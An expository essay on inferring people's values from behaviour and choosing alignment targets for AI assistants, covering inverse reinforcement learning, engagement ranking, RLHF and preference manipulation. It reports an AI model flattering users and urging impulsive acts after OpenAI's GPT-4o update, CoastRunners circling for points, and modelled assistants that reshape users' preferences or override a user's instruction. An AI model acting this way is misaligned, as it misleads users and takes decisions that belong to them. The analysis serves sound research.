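Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, since one can always suppose a planner that ignores the reward. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the proof already assumes we know what she would do in every situation. A machine designed to help her cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

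Opposite goals can lead to the same choice, even when people pursue their goals sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, he seems very confident, and she stays in for the final bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and infer from his confidence that his hand is even better. We can't tell from her bet which outcome she wants unless we know what she believes.

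### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. The theory that Marta is perfectly self-defeating is simpler than it sounds, at least if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a programmer can turn any pair (p, r) into (−p, −r) by adding a couple of minus signs, so the opposite of the correct explanation is almost exactly as simple as the correct one.

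Some useless explanations are simpler still:

- Marta wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless of the reward.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always maximises her immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always minimises her immediate reward.

All three explanations are hardly longer than a description of what she does. No explanation that fits her behaviour can be much shorter, because the description follows from it. A sensible explanation has to contain more. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of this effect for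 each product, as well as every other bias she has.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is always longer, citing the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. They do not prove this, since they would first have to define "sensible". But the point about minus signs does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't tell from simplicity alone whether a person is getting what she wants.

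### Building in particular mistakes

A researcher can make progress in inferring values from behaviour by assuming that people make certain kinds of mistake and not others. Evans and colleagues allowed for false beliefs and for a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. A person who discounts this way divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures her impatience. With k = 1 and the delay in days, she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 on day 30, much as Bernheim's impatient woman gives in on Friday.

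In one example, a diner walks through a small town with a vegetarian café and two identical doughnut shops. She passes the nearer doughnut shop, takes the shortest route towards the café, and goes into the second doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had wanted the café throughout, she would have walked past the second. Her behaviour makes sense if she values the café somewhat more but did not foresee the temptation. Another diner takes a longer route to the café that avoids the second doughnut shop, as someone who foresaw the temptation would.

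The inference also changes if the diners may have false beliefs. The first diner may not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open. The second may have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route, found it closed, and settled for the café. Many people offered explanations like these when Evans and colleagues told them nothing about what the diners knew or usually ate.

In the last test, a diner ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. Counting choices suggests that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour looked like an effort to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought she preferred the café.

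These examples show that a program can infer from someone's choices that she prefers the option she chose less often. But 54% of 50 people is hardly different from an even split, and human agreement would not show that the program was right about a real diner. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than other people's guesses. The program also could not infer that a diner hates the café and always does what she hates, because Evans and colleagues had excluded such people from the possibilities.

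### When the model of error is wrong

No researcher has a complete list of human errors, so any model used to infer a person's values from their behaviour is likely to be slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that small mistakes in such a model can lead to large errors in the inferred values. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If an observer is even slightly wrong about a person's discount factor, none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5, which is very large. The same holds if the observer is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

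Suppose that moving to the day shift would make Marta worse off by 95 now and better off by 10 in every later month. With a monthly discount factor of 0.90, the later gains are worth 90 now, so she is right to stay. With a factor of 0.91, they are worth about 101, so she should move. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.91 can explain her refusal only by supposing that the initial loss is larger than it is, that the later gains are smaller, or that she has made a mistake.

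Small errors in the observed frequencies can also reverse the inferred ranking of two options that someone chooses about equally often, since 51% and 49% imply opposite rankings. A wrong value of β does not change the ranking, because it only scales all the differences in value by the same factor.

These worst-case results show that large errors are possible for some rewards, not that they are typical. An observer who could rule out strange rewards in advance might avoid many of these errors, but he would then be assuming something about the person's values. Skalse and Abate also report a 2021 experimental study in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues tried many models of human error from psychology. A wrong model could badly distort the inferred reward, but the distortion shrank as the model became more accurate. Other researchers have tried to learn the errors from data and run into serious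 practical difficulties. Misjudging which options a person had can also be disastrous. An observer who thinks that the day shift pays as much as the night shift will greatly overestimate how much Marta likes working nights.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated what can happen when a computer treats errors as preferences. Their imaginary users watch videos partly because they like them and partly because of tricks such as cliffhangers. A system that knew everything about the users and maximised the number of videos they finished got them to finish about 77%. A system that always picked the video they would like best got them to finish 46%. But the users' average benefit was about −2.4 with the first system and +3 with the second, where 0 means that spending the time on something else would have been equally good.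 The simulation shows that people can finish more videos with a system that leaves them worse off, but it does not measure the size of this effect on real websites, because Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas behind the figures.

### People who are still learning

Most of this research treats a person's way of choosing as fixed, although people often have to find out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the viewer's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then learn which option is best for her, but they prove that no method can reliably recover how good the others are. If thrillers, comedies and westerns are worth 10, 9 and 0 to one viewer and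 10, 1 and 0 to another, both may end up watching only thrillers.

An observer can learn more by making stronger assumptions about how people choose, namely that the viewer follows the noisy-choice model and that her estimates of her own rewards become accurate. The comedies and westerns she still chooses then indicate how much she likes each genre. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who tracks how often the viewer chooses each option will do well over time.

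The details of a person's values matter for measuring her well-being. For example, we cannot work out Ann's equivalent income just from knowing that she would most like to be healthy and rich. Both assumptions also require that the person eventually discovers what is best for her. Marta may never do so, because she always turns down the day shift and learns nothing new about it.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

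An observer cannot separate someone's mistakes from her values, even with a complete record of her behaviour, unless he assumes something about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. With a strong enough assumption, choices can be enough to identify her values. For example, an observer who assumes that Marta is perfectly rational can conclude that she is right to stay on nights. But her choices cannot show whether she is perfectly rational, since the third Marta would make the same ones. To test the assumption, he needs other evidence, such as what she knows, how she reached her decision and what she says about it afterwards.

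Talking is behaviour too. A thoroughly self-defeating Marta would presumably also lie about what she wants, so her testimony would fit both r and −r. Testimony therefore helps only if we assume that people who have no reason to deceive us mostly say what they think. This is a much safer assumption than that people always choose what is best for them, and we rely on it all the time.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision also needs interpretation. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would have to trust that a variable called "Bob's behaviour" represents his behaviour, and human brains do not have labelled variables.

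People infer one another's values from behaviour every day, which is the most natural objection to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. We can usually tell when a friend has misread a menu, lost her temper or given in to temptation, and we often agree with one another about it. Gorman and Armstrong mention the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, which is so obvious that hardly anyone would think to state it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept all this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They suggest looking for the smallest set of such assumptions that would let us infer values from behaviour.

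The reply is good up to a point. We know that people generally eat when they are hungry and pull their hands away from hot stoves, so we would not take seriously the idea that Marta is self-defeating. This shared knowledge rules out all the absurd explanations and probably most of the merely strange ones. Like Hausman's platitudes, it also doesn't require us to agree on a theory of the good life first.

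Shared knowledge of human psychology is a less reliable guide where people disagree about what is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, from 1974, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Widely shared assumptions can also be wrong, as Barnes argues about the belief that disabled people who say they are content must have adapted to a bad life. An observer who knows only the psychology that everyone shares can reject the explanation that Marta is self-defeating, but cannot tell whether she likes nights or dreads change, because both are ordinary.

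The observer could ask Marta whether her refusals are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that a person's view of her own rationality settles the matter, because it can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. As with survey answers, the observer can ask again in different words and rely only on what stays the same. If Marta keeps saying that days would be better for her, he still has to assume that her considered view is a better guide to her values than her refusals, but she shares that assumption.

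## What AI systems should take as a person's good

Suppose the warehouse offers Marta the day shift a third time, and she tells the AI assistant that handles her messages to decline. The assistant has a record of her two earlier refusals, and of her once telling it that days would be better for her. It could send the refusal, remind her of what she said, or accept the shift on her behalf. What it does will depend on what its developers trained it to aim at.

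*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three problems: deciding what a system should aim at, finding out what people want, and dealing with wants that change. Better methods of inferring goals from behaviour would help only with the second. The developers would still have to decide whether Marta's order, her past refusals or her considered judgement should count.

### Six possible targets

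*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. The last column of the table gives the closest current method for each, though the matches are rough.

| Target | The system does | Closest current method |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Training on examples of good responses |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | The same, plus human ratings of responses |
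| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour suggests she prefers | Ranking feeds by engagement; inverse reinforcement learning |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were informed and rational | Reflective interviews, mostly in experiments |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Safety rules that protect users, in part |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society sees it | Written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec |

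Literal obedience can go badly wrong. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. In the computer game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score went round in circles and never finished the race. A system that follows people's intentions avoids such mistakes, but those intentions can be misinformed.

An AI system can infer revealed preferences from existing data and respond to them without waiting for orders. But people rarely face emergencies, so their past choices are a poor guide to what they would want in one. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and may want little because they have had little.

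Informed preferences correct for ignorance and poor reasoning, but a well-informed person can still want to harm herself or someone else. (Gabriel uses "informed preferences" and "ideal preferences" interchangeably.) A system that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves. Gabriel understands interests as goods such as health, security, education and relationships, and thinks most people accept the core of such a list. But theft can also be in a person's interest, even though she is not entitled to steal.

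Gabriel himself favours values, meaning principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. These principles concern what a system ought to do, which depends on more than the user's good. Marta's assistant, for example, should refuse to forge a doctor's note even if a week off would do her good. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. To weigh those claims, a system still needs some idea of what is good for the user. The user's life project is one candidate, and the closest option on Gabriel's list is informed preferences.

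### Learning from ratings

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a typical version, raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks. They then adjust the chatbot so that responses with high predicted ratings become more likely.

The reward model usually relies on the noisy-choice formula, which gives a response a higher score the more often raters prefer it. The score summarises stated preferences about responses, and the raters may not be the chatbot's users. A rater who likes a piece of advice also does not yet know what would happen if she took it.

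### Engagement and stated preferences

Some social media companies treat attention as a revealed preference. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would share a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this kind of ranking than with a chronological feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether users also wanted the tweets that the ranking showed them.

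They recruited 806 American Twitter users online in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

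| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of those opponents | −0.17 |

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, so engagement was a somewhat useful guide. It failed mainly for politics, where the ranking selected tweets that people were less likely to want.

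Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by that user's answers. The new feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

Saying whether you want to see a tweet is also a quick reaction, and someone who would rather not see her opponents' tweets may decide on reflection that she should. The study shows a gap between engagement and stated preferences, but it doesn't show how far either is from considered judgement. It also covers only one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

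### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier company statement that OpenAI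 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures, so we cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. But experiments show that people tend to reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies in which participants rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality than others, although it also finds that flattery can impair judgement.

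People may rate a conversation differently once they have acted on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that had the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were well below average when a conversation had actually distorted someone's value judgements or actions, but still above average when it had distorted their beliefs. Perhaps this is because people can regret acting on bad advice, but do not know when a belief they hold is false. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies.

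### Extrapolating what people want

If people's immediate reactions are unreliable, a system might instead estimate what they would want under better conditions. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish to be. The AI would follow these improved wishes where they converge.

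In a comment on a LessWrong essay by crazy88 and a co-author, Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. An accurate model of her decisions predicts that she will drink it. If an AI can separate her values from her beliefs, it can replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, run the model again and conclude that she should get water. But her behaviour alone does not show which parts of the model are values and which are beliefs or errors. Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, and says getting coherent advice out of it is not trivial.

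The essay asks whether Sobel's objections to ideal advisers also apply to this proposal. An extrapolated adviser might be unable to compare very different lives, or might conclude that the person it advises would be better off dead. Extrapolating Marta from age 20 and from age 50 could also produce two advisers who disagree. The essay considers simulating many versions of a person and letting them vote and trade, like members of a parliament. No single version would then have to live every life, although no member would fully know all the lives it votes on. A randomly chosen parliament might also contain many members whose lives had driven them mad. If the simulations were detailed enough, we might have moral duties to the members.

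Both Gwern and the essay reply to Sobel that the result can be useful without being perfect. But errors in the result matter more if a powerful system acts on it, and the person concerned would have no way to check it.

*Position* (2026) objects that the proposal still makes everything depend on what people would want, so the AI would deceive us if an idealised humanity approved of well-meant deception. The paper would require accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules regardless, because almost any goal depends on them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and favours helping many people and organisations pursue different goals.

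### Reasons behind preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating preferences as basic. It rejects the assumptions that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function and that rational agents must do so. It also denies that an AI system should serve one person by satisfying her preferences, or many people by satisfying their combined preferences. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that they may have no common scale for values such as friendship and achievement, and that what they want changes with time and context.

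Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each system follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A general-purpose assistant would do what a good assistant does. This helps in Marta's case, because a good human assistant who remembered what she had said might mention it before sending the refusal, but would not accept the shift for her. But the role does not settle which shift is better for her, and the assistant needs some view about that to know what is worth mentioning. Their criticism also counts less against a life project than against a reward function, because R can have gaps and a person reaches it by thinking about her reasons.

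Research on aligning AI with human values usually starts from preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 influential papers in the field and finds that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used utility maximisation. These figures may overstate how much the whole field relies on preferences, because the review considered only papers that cited at least one of four well-known works, three of them about learning from human preferences or feedback. Some classifications are also more reliable than others, as the people making them agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper based values on preferences or principles, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed.

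In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to use richer descriptions of values. They object to relying on preferences because a preference for career over relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. They also find written principles too vague. A chatbot told to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain only the concepts, and the instruction does not determine which of these is helpful.

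They propose instead what they call thick models of value, which restrict what can count as a value without saying which values people should hold. One restriction could be to count only what is itself part of living well, which would exclude acquiring wealth merely as a means. An interview method based on this idea asks people what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The method is meant to get past slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice" to the considerations that matter to people.

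Such an interview comes much closer to capturing a person's life project than a click or a rating does. But the restriction is not neutral, since it would exclude the answer of someone who has thought carefully and still values wealth for its own sake. Edelman and colleagues also concede that the approach is "still mostly theoretical" and has few implementations.

### Eliciting judgement through conversation

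In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested whether a system can learn a person's judgement by helping her to reflect. In their first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated apple picker was behaving respectfully towards other pickers. Each person commented on a few examples. The language model GPT-3.5 then suggested features she seemed to be relying on and others she might consider, and she replied. Afterwards, the participants labelled 50 scenarios.

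| Accuracy in predicting a person's labels | Apple picking (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| With the person's comments only | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |

In the second study, participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Reflection improved the language model's predictions in both studies, but in the car study a simple network given more examples did much better. Both samples were small and came from a single university. Newer language models might make better predictions from the same conversations.

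The dialogue may have improved the system's predictions partly by changing what participants thought, rather than only by uncovering what they already thought. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Researchers could check for this influence by giving similar people different suggestions and seeing whether they reach the same judgement. A system for measuring well-being would also have to ask people about their own lives, which are harder to judge than an apple picker.

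### The case for following instructions

Even if a system could learn people's considered judgements, there are good reasons for it to stay close to what they say and choose. Marta can see whether her assistant sent the message she asked for. If it acted on her ideal preferences instead, it could replace her view with its own or its developer's, as an official could. A single model may also advise millions of people, so one mistaken idea of the good life could affect all of them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that welfare economists protect pluralism when they avoid judging what a good life is, but warns that this restraint becomes fragile once AI systems shape the preferences they observe.

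These reasons are stronger when a system acts than when it gives advice. If the assistant accepts the day shift after Marta told it to decline, it makes a decision that belongs to her, even if working days really is better for her. It can instead remind her of what she said and ask whether she still wants to decline, which uses her considered judgement and leaves the decision to her. An assistant that questioned every order would quickly become tiresome, so developers have to decide which conflicts are serious enough to raise. A job that is ruining someone's sleep seems more worth raising than a small lapse from a diet.

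### Systems that change what people want

An assistant that follows instructions can still influence what its user asks for next. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward r_θ(s, a) that depends on the person's state of mind θ. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, the assistant may earn more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

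Training an AI assistant on satisfaction scores creates a new way for preferences to adapt. Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately make people content with little, but training can have this effect without anyone intending it, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. An assistant could raise Marta's score just by lowering her aspirations. If that is easier than finding her a better job, training will favour it.

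In another example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. He values the first exposure at −100 under his present preferences and each later one at 100 under his new preferences. A system that adds up Bob's rewards as he would rate them at the time will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Planning further ahead can also prevent harm, since clickbait attracts users now but loses their trust later. If OpenAI looked beyond short-term feedback, it could detect flattery that users come to regret, but it would still miss influence that they come to like.

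Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should serve.

| The system serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final preferences | Ignores what people wanted before they changed |
| Initial preferences | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Preferences they would have had without the system | Cannot help them improve on those preferences |
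| Preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Preferences now, ignoring all later effects | Still permits some influence, and makes the system less useful |
| One privileged set, such as extrapolated volition | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences they could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The last rule lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. It protects Bob, but a gambler's wish to go on gambling could block help he would otherwise welcome. The rule is similar to using only the rankings shared by Voorhoeve's artist and the banker he might become, and it leaves the same hard cases unresolved. The formal model cannot resolve them, because the numbers for Bob could equally describe a man who dreads opera and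 comes to love it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may shift someone's preferences, in a single step and in total, from how they would have developed under some baseline. These caps could limit manipulation, but they restrict the size of a change whatever its cause, so they might also stop an assistant from telling Cathy that she is not allergic to cats.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) addresses the opposite danger, that assistants will hold people to their old values. In its simulations, stronger anchoring to past preferences made the population worse off. The paper suggests that assistants should update their models of users quickly, but an assistant that did so would also follow Bob into his conspiracy theories.

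*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends studying how an interaction shapes later requests, since a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* would also ask whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can leave, and can still revise their aims. Developers can test some of this without first deciding which preferences are right. They could ask Marta to compare the two shifts before she starts using the assistant, and have someone with no stake in the answer ask her again a year later. If she has come to prefer nights, her reasons may show whether she learned something new or the assistant talked her into it.
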